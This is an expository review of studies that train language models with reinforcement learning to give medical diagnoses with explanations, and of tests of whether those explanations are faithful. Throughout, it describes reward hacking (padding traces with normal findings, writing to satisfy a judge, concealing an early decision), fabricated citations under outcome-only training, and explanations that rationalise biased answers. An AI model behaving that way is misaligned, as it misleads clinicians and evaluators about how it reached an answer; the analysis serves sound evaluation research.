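### Dementia diagnosis from MRI reports

Zamai and colleagues used GRPO for a version of the dementia task because they had no written reasoning to train on. The software that turns each MRI scan into a text report measures more than 130 brain structures relative to the volume inside the skull. It compares the results with norms from 2,944 scans of healthy people and describes them using a seven-point scale from severe atrophy to severe enlargement.

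The data came from 615 participants, with 310 for training, 122 for validation and 183 for testing. The model had to choose between Alzheimer's disease, the three subtypes of frontotemporal dementia and normal ageing. The test set had 94 healthy people and 44 patients with Alzheimer's disease, but only 22 with the behavioural variant, 12 with the nonfluent variant and 11 with the semantic variant.

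The reward had two parts, each worth up to 1 point:

- Format: a quarter point each for a reasoning block followed directly by the answer, a single well-formed answer block, a top diagnosis that the software could extract, and a list with all the expected diagnoses and no others. An output with several diagnoses in first place could earn at most a quarter point in total.
- Accuracy: 1 point if the top diagnosis was correct, and otherwise 0.

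Neither part of the reward depends on what the reasoning block contains. The accuracy reward also does not depend on the order of the remaining diagnoses, so the model can rank the second and third possibilities badly without losing reward.

For each training case, the model wrote six outputs. Zamai and colleagues adopted the length correction from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* but kept the division by the standard deviation, because training went worse without it. They set ε to 0.2 and β, the weight of the penalty that holds the model close to its starting point, to 0.005. With β at zero, the model began to write incoherent text and drifted away from its medical knowledge. The reward alone therefore did not keep the explanations sensible, and their fluency probably depends a good deal on the penalty.

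#### Accuracy before and after training

Zamai and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and reported F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's positive diagnoses that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds). Macro-F1 is the average of the five groups' F1 scores, so the 11 patients with the semantic variant count as much as the 94 healthy people.

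| Model | Healthy | Alzheimer's | Behavioural variant | Nonfluent variant | Semantic variant | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before GRPO | 64.9 | 31.8 | 54.1 | 15.4 | 36.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after GRPO | 85.9 | 53.3 | 73.2 | 41.7 | 71.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o, no further training | 70.8 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 19.1 | 48.5 | 48.3 |
| Image classifier | 88.4 | 72.5 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 78.3 | 62.8 |
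| Classifier on the brain measurements | 86.4 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 0.0 | 84.2 | 62.9 |

The other three models also improved by 19 to 25 points of macro-F1, a large gain from 310 training cases. Llama-3.1-8B overtook GPT-4o by a wide margin, though GPT-4o is a general model that Zamai and colleagues had not trained for the task.

The comparison with the classifiers is less favourable than it looks from the last column. Llama's lead of about two points over the image classifier, a neural network trained directly on the scans, comes from the nonfluent variant, which has only 12 test patients. On the other four groups, the image classifier averages 75.4 and Llama 70.9. The difference is greatest for Alzheimer's disease, where Llama trails by 19 points. Two other models, Qwen-3 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, became slightly worse at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease during training, although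 their macro-F1 rose by about 20 points or more.

The data also contain a possible shortcut. All the patients with Alzheimer's disease came from one research project and all those with frontotemporal dementia from another, while the healthy participants came from both. If the projects' scans differed systematically, a model could use that difference to tell the two diseases apart. The text reports would include the difference only if it changed the measured volumes, so using them may prevent some of these shortcuts. Llama's low scores for Alzheimer's disease don't suggest that it found a very effective one.

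#### Are the explanations "causally grounded"?

Zamai and colleagues do not test this claim in their appendices either. The appendices contain a generated report next to a radiologist's report of the same scan, training curves, details of the classifiers, and the full outputs of the four trained models for one patient. None of this involves changing a trace, or a finding in the report, to see whether the diagnosis changes.

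Their argument depends on a contrast between reasoning traces and heatmaps, which mark influential regions of a scan after the decision and play no part in it. But an explanation can describe a decision's causes without being one of them, as a heatmap does when it correctly marks the regions that influenced a classifier. A trace can also influence the diagnosis and still leave out the finding that mattered most.

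The rise in accuracy also doesn't show that the model relied on the reasoning it wrote. The last classifier in the table, a support vector machine, uses the same brain measurements that the software turns into reports. It writes no reasoning, yet its macro-F1 is within about two points of the trained Llama's, and it does better on Alzheimer's disease. Llama may decide differently, but a model can get most of the available accuracy by mapping patterns of atrophy straight onto diagnoses, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the written comparison of diseases was necessary.

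The qualitative evidence is a little better. In Zamai and colleagues' examples, the models weigh findings for and against each disease, return to earlier conclusions and write up to three times as much about difficult cases. We would expect this if the models used their traces to work out the answer, but also if they had learned how doctors write about difficult cases. The trained Llama-3.1 wrote fairly short justifications and had the highest macro-F1, while the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote much longer ones and scored 5.5 points lower. The two models had different starting points, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that writing more improved the diagnoses.

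This system would be fairly easy to test directly because its input is text. In cases where the trace cites severe atrophy of the left temporal lobe, researchers could change "severe" to "mild" in the report and see whether the diagnosis changes. They could also keep the report the same, replace the trace with one that supports a different diagnosis, and let the model complete the answer.

Even if single traces were faithful, the one the doctor sees might not fully explain the system's decision, because that decision comes from a vote among nine traces. With five possible diagnoses, three votes can be enough to win. The winning traces may also give different reasons, so whether the doctor reads about the temporal lobe or the hippocampus can depend on chance. A vote count and a list of the findings that the winning traces share would describe the decision better than one trace does.

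### Fine-tuning followed by GRPO in radiology

Many developers apply supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results after each stage. The models read chest X-ray reports and listed which of 13 findings the reports documented, such as pneumonia, fractures or support devices. This is easier than diagnosing dementia from patterns of atrophy, because the report often names the finding.

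In the first stage, Wei and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 reports that GPT-4o had labelled, leaving the reasoning section of the target texts empty. In the second stage, they trained them with GRPO on the same reports, using a reward weighted 80% on accuracy (the average of precision and recall) and 20% on format. An output lost the whole format reward if its reasoning section was empty or only repeated the list of findings. The prompt for this stage included an example of a completed reasoning section.

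Wei and colleagues tested three small models on radiologist-labelled reports from three collections. The table gives micro-F1, which is calculated over all findings pooled together, and reasoning recall, which is the share of true findings that the model's reasoning mentions. *MedCaseReasoning* uses the name "reasoning recall" for a different measure. The F1 scores after fine-tuning are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

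| Test reports and model | F1: untrained | F1: after SFT | F1: after GRPO | Reasoning recall: untrained | Reasoning recall: after SFT | Reasoning recall: after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (100), Llama-3.1-8B | 22.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 64.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR, Qwen-2.5-3B | 22.0 | 64.4 | 72.9 | 43.5 | 45.6 | 72.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR, Phi-3 | 42.8 | 63.5 | 71.2 | 40.0 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
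| NIH-CXR (50), Llama-3.1-8B | 18.5 | 84.7 | 86.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 56.7 |
| NIH-CXR, Qwen-2.5-3B | 24.0 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 46.2 | 65.0 | 79.2 |
| NIH-CXR, Phi-3 | 39.1 | 61.1 | 68.9 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 69.2 |
| MIDRC (50), Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 89.5 | 96.7 | 27.7 | 0.0 | 79.8 |
| MIDRC, Qwen-2.5-3B | 19.3 | 67.0 | 66.1 | 36.2 | 52.9 | 66.4 |
| MIDRC, Phi-3 | 18.6 | 53.0 | 53.5 | 37.8 | 49.6 | 58.8 |

Fine-tuning produced most of the gain in classification. Averaged over the nine rows, it raised F1 by about 47 points, and GRPO added about 4. The gain from GRPO is also less certain. On a larger test set of 1,000 reports, GRPO raised the scores of Qwen and Phi-3 by 5 to 7 points but lowered Llama's slightly, from 80.9 to 80.4. Wei and colleagues point out that GPT-4o labelled both this set and the training data, so a fine-tuned model that learned GPT-4o's mistakes would score too high on it.

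Fine-tuning and GRPO affected reasoning recall differently across models. Llama's reasoning disappeared after fine-tuning, and GRPO restored it. Wei and colleagues attribute the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases an earlier ability. A simpler explanation is that Llama learned to leave out its reasoning because its training examples contained none. Wei and colleagues also write that GRPO repaired losses from fine-tuning in Qwen and Phi-3, but reasoning recall in those two models never fell after fine-tuning. The share of a model's predicted findings that its reasoning supported did fall in three of six comparisons.

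Reasoning recall partly measures classification, because a model that recognises more findings can also mention more of them. After GRPO, the models named more findings in most of the tests, so reasoning recall would rise somewhat even if they explained each finding no better than before.

Llama's results after supervised fine-tuning matter most for faithfulness. The model only repeated its list of findings where the reasoning should have been, yet its F1 was between 78 and 90, so it evidently didn't need written reasoning to get from the report to the findings. GRPO then rewarded the model for filling in the reasoning section, and it did. F1 rose by another 2 to 7 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps small models classify more accurately. They may be right, but GRPO also rewarded correct findings directly. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a model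 trained with GRPO to give findings without reasoning.

They did compare GRPO with further fine-tuning on 200 examples of reasoning written by GPT-4o. On the MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR reports, the fine-tuning gave higher reasoning recall than GRPO for all three models. For MIDRC, the published intervals for reasoning recall are identical to those for F1, which looks like a copying error. Fine-tuning on a small set of written examples was at least as good as GRPO at getting the models to mention the right findings. GRPO gave the higher F1 in only five of the nine comparisons.

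Two radiologists also compared the reasoning from before and after GRPO on 50 reports, without knowing which was which. One preferred the later version in 30 cases and the earlier one in 17. The other preferred the later version in 18 and the earlier one in 11, with no preference in the rest. Both favored the later version overall, but neither result is statistically significant by a simple sign test (p ≈ 0.08 and 0.27). The radiologists judged whether the reasoning agreed with the report and with the correct list of findings, so their preferences concern its accuracy and its grounding in the evidence.

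The explanation that a user of this system would read is further removed from the decision than a single reasoning trace, because a model that did not make the classification writes it afterwards. The trained model produces five outputs, and a majority vote settles the list of findings. The original model, without the fine-tuning, then receives the five reasoning traces and the final list. Its instructions are to explain the list using only evidence from the traces, which helps with grounding, and to hide the fact that it is summarising. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the traces were faithful or whether the summary keeps what mattered in them, and the explanation can be faithful only if both are true.

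## Rewards for the explanation itself

A process reward depends on the content of the reasoning, not just on the answer. In the dementia case, it could score the output with the invented haemorrhage lower than one that described the scan correctly, even though both gave the right diagnosis.

Training produces far too much reasoning for doctors to read, so developers automate the checking. *FaithMed*, for example, describes 300 rounds of updates with 32 questions per round and eight attempts at each question, or 76,800 attempts for a single model. A model can compare each claim with the source it cites, or grade the reasoning against criteria that clinicians wrote. Simple rules can test for things that a diagnostic guideline requires. If a radiologist has already reported on the scan, software can compare the reasoning with that report.

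### Checking claims against cited sources

*MedAgent-R1* describes a model that alternates between reasoning and searching medical sources. It can search clinical guidelines and drug information, a database of linked medical facts, and research abstracts. It then writes an evidence summary, in which each claim should cite the supporting search result by number, before giving its answer.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 38,000 examples. To create each example, GPT-4o planned what to look up for the question, and a larger Qwen model ran the searches and wrote the text. They kept only examples with a correct answer and claims that were, on average, reasonably well supported. They then trained the fine-tuned model with GRPO on 12,000 other questions, with eight attempts at each.

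During this second stage, a natural language inference (NLI) model checks the claims. It estimates the probability that one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The total reward is

*R* = accuracy × gate + 0.5 × grounding + 0.2 × validity + 0.1 × conciseness

- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- Grounding, which the paper calls the faithfulness reward, starts with a score for each claim. The score is the highest entailment probability among the search results that the claim cites, or 0 if it cites none. If every claim scores above 0.7, grounding is the average of the scores. If any claim does not, grounding is −0.5.
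- The gate is 1 if grounding is positive and 0 otherwise.
- Validity is the share of searches that return relevant material.
- Conciseness is −1/8 for each search, down to a minimum of −1.

The threshold applies to each claim separately because an average can hide a bad claim. Scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.20 average 0.72, which would pass.

The other terms make the reward harder to game. Without the conciseness term, a model could run many searches and attach several citations to every claim to raise the chance that one supports it. The validity term discourages vague queries. Skipping the search does not help either, because claims without sources lower the grounding score to −0.5.

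#### A correct answer with one unsupported claim

The paper's example is a treatment question, but the scoring would work the same way for a diagnosis. A 62-year-old man has newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and had a heart attack two years ago. The right choice is metformin plus empagliflozin, a diabetes drug that also lowers cardiovascular risk. A model trained with an outcome-only reward chose this combination, but it also wrote, without a citation, that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a large trial. Those events fell by 14%, and the 38% reduction was in cardiovascular deaths.

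Suppose that a model runs three relevant searches for this patient and writes three claims: what the guideline recommends, what the trial found, and that the drug is suitable for the patient's kidney function. If the claims have entailment scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 (invented numbers), grounding is 0.90 and the total reward is

1 + 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 3/8 = 1.61

Now suppose that the claim about the trial gives the wrong figure and scores only 0.10. Grounding falls to −0.5 and the gate closes, so the total is

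0 − 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 3/8 = −0.09

| Output | Accuracy credit | Grounding | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all claims supported | 1 | 0.90 | 1.61 |
| Correct answer, one claim unsupported | 0 | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| Wrong answer, all claims supported | 0 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Wrong answer, one claim unsupported | 0 | −0.50 | −0.09 |

Once the gate closes, a correct answer gets no more reward than a wrong one. A wrong answer with good citations scores higher than a correct answer with one bad claim. This scoring could have made the model less accurate, but it did not in the experiments.

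#### What the gate changed

The researchers compared three versions of the model. Both reinforcement learning versions started from the fine-tuned one.

| Measure | After SFT | After outcome-only training | After training with the gate | GPT-4o with the same search tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% | 84.3% |
| Fabrication rate | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
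| Evidence completeness (0–100) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| HealthBench Safety (0–100) | 50.5 | 51.3 | 64.5 | 61.5 |

The fabrication rate is the share of claims that have no citation or cite only sources that do not support them. Evidence completeness measures how well the model's claims match a list that three physicians drew up for each of 800 questions.

Outcome-only training raised accuracy by 5 points but nearly doubled the fabrication rate, even though nothing in an outcome-only reward favours unsupported claims. The researchers suggest that the model can often answer from memory, which is easier than reasoning from the search results, so it keeps the format of an evidence summary but fills it with things it remembers. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with fabrication rates of 15.2%, 30.5% and 4.3%.

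Outcome-only training raised the model's average score across five quality ratings from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 but lowered its rating for factual support from 3.25 to 2.82, so the average alone would have hidden the decline.

With both the gate and the grounding term, the fabrication rate fell to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy. The rate was 12.8% when the researchers removed only the gate and 28.5% when they removed both. The grounding term therefore accounts for most of the reduction, though the gate clearly adds to it. The conciseness term made little difference.

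The gate also encourages the model to write fewer claims, since each one is another chance to fail. The rise in evidence completeness suggests that the model did not simply cut claims. When the researchers doubled the weight on grounding, evidence completeness rose to 86.2, but accuracy fell by about a point and the model began to hedge.

The safety result comes from 1,000 patient consultations in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Outcome-only training improved the accuracy of the advice by 9.5 points over SFT but its safety by only 0.8, which is not statistically significant. Training with the gate raised safety by 13.2 points over outcome-only training (95% interval 10.5 to 15.9), which suggests that a model that learns to claim only what its sources support also gives more careful advice. The researchers scored the answers with GPT-5.5 and their own rubric, so the figures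 are not comparable with official HealthBench results.

### Criteria written by clinicians

*FaithMed* also trains models that search before they answer, but it grades every step of the reasoning instead of a summary at the end. Clinicians helped design yes-or-no criteria for the five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. The researchers tried 26 criteria on 300 reasoning traces. They merged criteria that nearly always agreed, dropped those that almost every trace met or failed, and rewrote those that rarely applied. A medical expert made the final edits to the remaining 15.

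During training, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite grades each step on the criteria that apply to it. For example, the first step should state the clinical question, and a step that follows a search should describe the results accurately. The algorithm compares each step only with steps at a similar point in other attempts, such as those that follow similar search results. It multiplies the resulting process advantage by 0.05 and adds it to the usual advantage for a correct answer.

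Scoring steps separately made a large difference. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

| Reward | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Correct answer, plus one process score for the whole trace | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Correct answer, plus a process score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

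If the whole trace gets one score, a well-chosen search can lose credit because the model misread the results two steps later. The training signal for early steps is noisy because it also depends on later ones.

The July 2026 version of *FaithMed* reports the gain over outcome-only training as 5.8% in its abstract but 10.8% in its introduction. The benchmark results fit the smaller figure, with gains of 6.8 and 4.7 points for the two models. More than half of the larger model's average gain comes from one benchmark of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%.

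The trained models scored about 15 points higher on the criteria, on average, than untrained models that used the same search tools. The larger model's score for appraising evidence, for example, rose from 26.1 to 48.5. The main results do not include criterion scores for the models trained with an outcome-only reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the process reward.

A model can meet some of these criteria without reasoning in the way they describe. One criterion requires the trace to name a tempting first hypothesis, find evidence against it and switch to a better one. A model that recognises the disease immediately could meet it by inventing a mistake and correcting it. The trained models probably did not do this often, since even the larger model scored only 19.1 on the group of criteria that includes this one.

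### Rules for structure and guidelines

The reward in *Clinical-R1* relies on rules and needs no language model as a judge. A model with 3 billion parameters writes a diagnostic section, which has to separate a first impression from a more careful analysis, and then a conclusion. The reward is the sum of

- 10 points for the correct answer
- 1 point for the required structure
- half a point if the conclusion refers back to the diagnostic section
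- up to half a point for staying on task, which discourages irrelevant text and switches to another language.

GRPO can magnify the half-point reward for referring back, even though the answer is worth 10 points. Suppose all five attempts at a question are correct and well structured, and two of them also refer back. Those two score 12 and the others 11.5. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.22 and −0.82. These advantages would be the same if two attempts were correct, three were wrong, and everything else were equal. On questions the model always gets right, the half-point reward therefore becomes the main thing it learns from.

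The rules do not check whether any statement is true, and the results reflect this. The table shows the effect on MedQA for models first trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, with the original model for comparison. Language models counted the claims.

| Measure on MedQA | Original model | SFT, then ordinary GRPO | SFT, then the *Clinical-R1* reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.0% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
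| Sound medical claims per answer | 6.38 | 11.09 | 12.95 |
| Links from case findings to inferences per answer | 3.92 | 4.72 | 5.76 |
| Hallucinations per answer | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

On MedQA and the two other benchmarks, the model trained with the richer reward produced fewer hallucinations than the one trained with ordinary GRPO, but more than the original model. On MedQA, it also made about twice as many sound claims per answer as the original model, so hallucinations became rarer relative to sound claims, even though each answer contained slightly more of them.

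The system in *EMAD* reads a brain MRI together with clinical data, such as memory tests and spinal fluid results, and writes a report that classifies the patient as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or demented. One reward scores the report with rules based on guideline criteria from the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association. A report earns 40% of this score for using one of the standard categories without contradiction, 30% for giving the status of three biomarkers, and 30% for covering memory, executive function, spatial ability and language. A second reward comes from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which checks whether the reasoning entails the diagnosis, and a third is for format.

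The researchers added the rewards one at a time and tested the system on telling normal ageing from mild impairment.

| Training | Accuracy | Agreement with the guideline | Reasoning entails the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 91.3% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Format reward | 91.5% | 74.1% | 69.1% |
| Format and guideline rewards | 92.1% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
| All three rewards | 92.8% | 90.8% | 87.6% |

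Each reward mostly improved what it measured, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points overall. The entailment reward targets consistency between the reasoning and the diagnosis, so it should discourage reports that describe normal biomarkers and then diagnose dementia. But reasoning that just states the diagnosis also entails it, so a report can score high without arguing for its diagnosis.

*EMAD* also links each sentence of the report to an entry in the patient's data. After the model writes the sentences, a separate component matches them to the most similar entries, and its top choice is right about 65% of the time. These links help readers check the sentences but do not show that the entries led the model to write them.

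### Steps taken from radiologists' reports

In *ChestX-Reasoner*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) used radiology reports to train a model that reads chest X-rays directly. They gave GPT-4o a question, its answer and the radiologist's report. GPT-4o planned which findings to discuss, looked them up in the report and joined them into a reasoning trace. If the report did not mention a finding, GPT-4o treated it as normal. This produced 59,000 training examples with reasoning, alongside 1.2 million with only answers.

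The findings come from a doctor, so they should be more reliable than findings a language model supplies from memory. But GPT-4o was given the answer when it arranged them into traces, so the traces are still written to justify the label. Sometimes the findings contradict the label. In one reference trace, the heart is not enlarged, the lungs show no significant opacity and fluid in the lungs is unlikely, yet the final answer is the option listing an enlarged heart, lung opacity and fluid. A model that imitates this trace learns to give an answer that contradicts its own reasoning.

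After supervised fine-tuning, Fan and colleagues applied GRPO with rewards for format and the correct answer. For the examples with reports, they added a factuality reward equal to the share of findings in the trace that agree with the radiologist's report. They counted a normal finding as correct even if the report did not mention it, because they assumed that doctors leave out normal findings but rarely miss abnormal ones.

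This assumption is reasonable, but it lets a model raise its factuality score without removing invented abnormalities. A trace with one real and one invented abnormality has a factuality of 0.5. If the model adds six normal findings that the report does not mention, such as "no rib fracture", factuality rises to 7/8, or about 0.88.

Fan and colleagues scored the traces by averaging three measures: factuality, how many of the reference findings the trace covers, and how many of the trace's own findings belong to the reference reasoning. The last measure would penalise padding. The untrained model scored 0.349, the model with all the training except the process reward scored 0.512, and adding the process reward raised the score to 0.525. An increase of 0.04 in factuality alone would account for that last small gain, so the improvement may be limited to factuality, the part of the score that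 the model was trained on.

### When the training checker resembles the evaluator

Every automatic checker makes mistakes, so there is a risk of reward hacking. In a test on 200 pairs of texts, the NLI model in *MedAgent-R1* caught 84% of unsupported claims, but about one in eight of the claims it flagged did have support. If the evaluator makes the same mistakes as the checker, the measured improvement will be larger than the real one. The five studies differ a good deal in how well they guard against this.

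| Study | Checker during training | Evaluation of the reasoning | Human check of the trained model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MedAgent-R1* | NLI model | GPT-5.5, repeated with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Physicians judged 300 claims and rated 200 answers |
| *FaithMed* | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite with 15 criteria | The same 15 criteria | Clinicians annotated selected cases |
| *Clinical-R1* | Rules for structure and references | Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5, with separate measures | None |
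| *EMAD* | Guideline rules and an NLI model | Guideline consistency and an NLI model | None reported for the rewarded properties |
| Fan and colleagues | Agreement with the radiologist's report | The same measure, averaged with two others | None; radiologists rated the reference traces |

*MedAgent-R1* has the strongest safeguards. With Gemini as the judge, the fabrication rates were 17.2%, 32.5% and 5.2%, almost the same as with GPT-5.5. Two physicians judged 300 claims from the outcome-only and gated models, agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91% of them, and found fabrication rates of 29.9% and 5.2%, respectively. It is slightly odd that these are so close to the overall rates, since the researchers deliberately oversampled claims that GPT-5.5 considered unsupported, which should have raised both. Still, the difference between the models is far too large to be due to the choice of judge.

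The researchers also looked for signs of gaming. Training with the gate did not make the claims vaguer, and their overlap in wording with the sources rose only slightly, from 0.31 for the fine-tuned model to 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search queries did not become much more similar to the answers.

The reward and the fabrication rate both depend on whether a claim follows from the source it cites, so a different evaluator cannot correct a weakness in that criterion. As the researchers acknowledge, a summary can meet the criterion and still mislead by leaving out a caveat or stressing a minor result. Evidence completeness covers part of this gap because it compares the claims with what physicians thought the summary should contain.

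*FaithMed* uses the same criteria for training and evaluation, and its main text does not name a separate judge, so the rise in criterion scores is weak evidence of better reasoning. The gain in accuracy is more convincing, because a model cannot get more exam questions right just by writing explanations that Gemini scores highly. *Clinical-R1* uses an evaluation quite different from its reward, which makes its results more convincing, but that evaluation depends entirely on language models, and the researchers say that human evaluation is still needed.

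The entailment result in *EMAD* is the hardest to interpret. Both the reward and the measure of improvement came from an NLI model, and the paper does not say that these were different models. The rise from 68.2% to 87.6% could partly reflect the system learning phrases that the NLI model classifies as entailed.

### Deciding first and citing afterwards

Even a perfect checker would not establish whether an explanation is causally faithful, because none of these rewards depends on how the model would have answered with different evidence. Training aimed at causal dependence tries to control this. An entailment score compares two texts, so it is the same whether the model derived its answer from the source or chose the answer first and then found support for it. The language-clinic explanation would therefore score well under all of these rewards.

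In the diabetes example in *MedAgent-R1*, the gated model's explanation is well grounded, but the model seems to have picked the drug before seeing the evidence for it. The model first found a guideline that recommended metformin and a second drug from either of two classes. Its next query named empagliflozin, which no search result had mentioned. That query returned the trial report, which the model cited accurately.

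*FaithMed* has a criterion that fails a search if the model has mostly committed to an answer and is searching only to confirm it. But the judge has to decide this from the text alone. A model that has already settled on Wilson disease would fail if it wrote that it was searching to confirm the diagnosis, but would pass if it wrote as if the question were still open. Training on this criterion could therefore teach a model to conceal an early decision instead of waiting for the evidence.

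Some evidence suggests that rewards for grounding can still change what the answer depends on. *MedAgent-R1* measured the model's accuracy after replacing all search results with results for unrelated questions, or with a notice that the search had found nothing.

| Model | Real search results | Results for other questions | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| After outcome-only training | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
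| After training with the gate | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

With irrelevant documents, the outcome-only model lost only 5 points, which fits the idea that it answers from memory. The gated model lost 17. These differences are approximate because the first column repeats the averages for the full benchmarks, while the other two columns seem to come from the 800-question set. Comparing the models within the second column avoids this problem, and there the gated model scored 11 points lower than the outcome-only model with the same irrelevant documents.

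This is a change in causal dependence, which training did not directly reward. A likely reason is that the model earns no accuracy credit for a remembered answer if it cannot find support for it, so following the documents becomes the better strategy. But the gated model still answered 58.5% of the questions correctly with irrelevant documents, well above chance, so on many questions it evidently does not need the sources it cites. The researchers say their method can enforce evidence grounding but not causal faithfulness.

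The test also replaces every document at once, so it cannot show which cited claims affected the model's answer. For the diabetes patient, a more informative test would replace only the trial report with one showing no benefit from empagliflozin. If the model still recommended the drug, the trial was not the reason for its choice.

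## Tests that change what the model is told

Researchers can test an explanation without looking inside the model by changing one thing in the input and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer depends on something the explanation leaves out, or does not depend on anything the explanation cites, the explanation probably does not describe what produced the answer. In the dementia case, a researcher could delete the words "language clinic", then restore them and delete the finding of temporal atrophy, and compare the two effects with the reasons given in the trace.

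*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from outside medicine. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good qualities. Over 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited skills, traits and age, and none mentioned gender.

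The example follows Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* was one of the first studies to document unfaithful explanations from language models. They gave models questions that invited a biased answer, such as one based on a social stereotype, and added weak evidence that could justify either choice. The models' explanations used this evidence to rationalize answers that the bias had influenced. Turpin and colleagues found similar effects from a user's suggestion and from the position of the correct option.

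Such tests are still rare in medicine. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, found only one clinical study that removes evidence to see whether the answer depends on it, but there are at least two others.

### Removing the facts that an explanation cites

Afolabi and colleagues ran four experiments on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the experiments used the same 100 MedQA questions. In the first experiment, the model answered each question in at most five steps, and each step had to include an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time in the question and asked it again.

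One question describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. His neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, contain large bubbles with microbes inside. The correct answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The model's explanation quoted all three findings, so the researchers asked the question three more times, blanking out a different finding each time.

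They summarized the results with three measures:

- Causal density is the share of removals that change the answer, averaged over questions.
- The damage rate covers only questions that the model first answered correctly. It is the average share of removals that make the answer wrong.
- The rescue rate covers only questions that the model first answered wrongly. It is the average share of removals that make the answer correct.

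Here is an invented example with three questions.

| Question | First answer | Removals | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 5 | One removal made the answer wrong |
| 2 | Correct | 4 | The answer never changed |
| 3 | Wrong | 4 | One removal made the answer correct, and another led to a different wrong answer |

Causal density is (1/5 + 0 + 2/4) / 3 = 0.23. The damage rate is (1/5 + 0) / 2 = 0.10, and the rescue rate is 1/4 = 0.25. The rescue rate is much higher than the damage rate, even though one removal hurt and one helped.

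The real results were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy, full question | Accuracy after removals | Causal density | Damage rate | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 78% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 84% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

About 90% of removals left the answer unchanged. Afolabi and colleagues see this as a sign that the explanations often fail to reflect how the models decide. Because the rescue rate exceeds the damage rate for every model, they also conclude that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them.

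That conclusion is wrong because the two rates cover very different numbers of questions. For GPT-5, a damage rate of 0.05 on 92 questions means losing about 4.6 correct answers, while a rescue rate of 0.31 on 8 questions means gaining about 2.5. The net loss of about two answers matches the fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%. By the same calculation, Claude loses about 9.5 answers and gains 2, and Gemini loses 8 and gains 2.4. (The paper's text gives Claude's fall in accuracy as one point, but its results table gives eight, which fits the damage and rescue rates.) So removing cited facts usually lost more correct answers than it gained, as one would expect if the models used those facts.

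The rescue rates are also imprecise because they are based on only 8 to 14 questions per model. For GPT-5, the 95% interval is 0.18 to 0.44.

#### Unstable answers

A high rescue rate may simply mean the model was unsure. When a model barely prefers a wrong option, almost any change to the question can make it choose another, which will sometimes be the correct one. Judging by GPT-5's figures, more than half of the removals changed its answer on questions it had got wrong, compared with 5% on those it had got right.

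Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found the same pattern in a larger experiment. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed each concept's explicit mention from the question and asked again. Overall, 23% of removals changed the answer, with a rate of 21% when the first answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong.

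Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models may reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that the models are confident in their correct answers. An easy case often contains several clues to the diagnosis, so a model can still get it right without one of them.

They also asked GPT-4o-mini to reword each question while keeping all the clinical details. Comparing the effects of rewording and removal gives a rough idea of how many changes are due to general instability.

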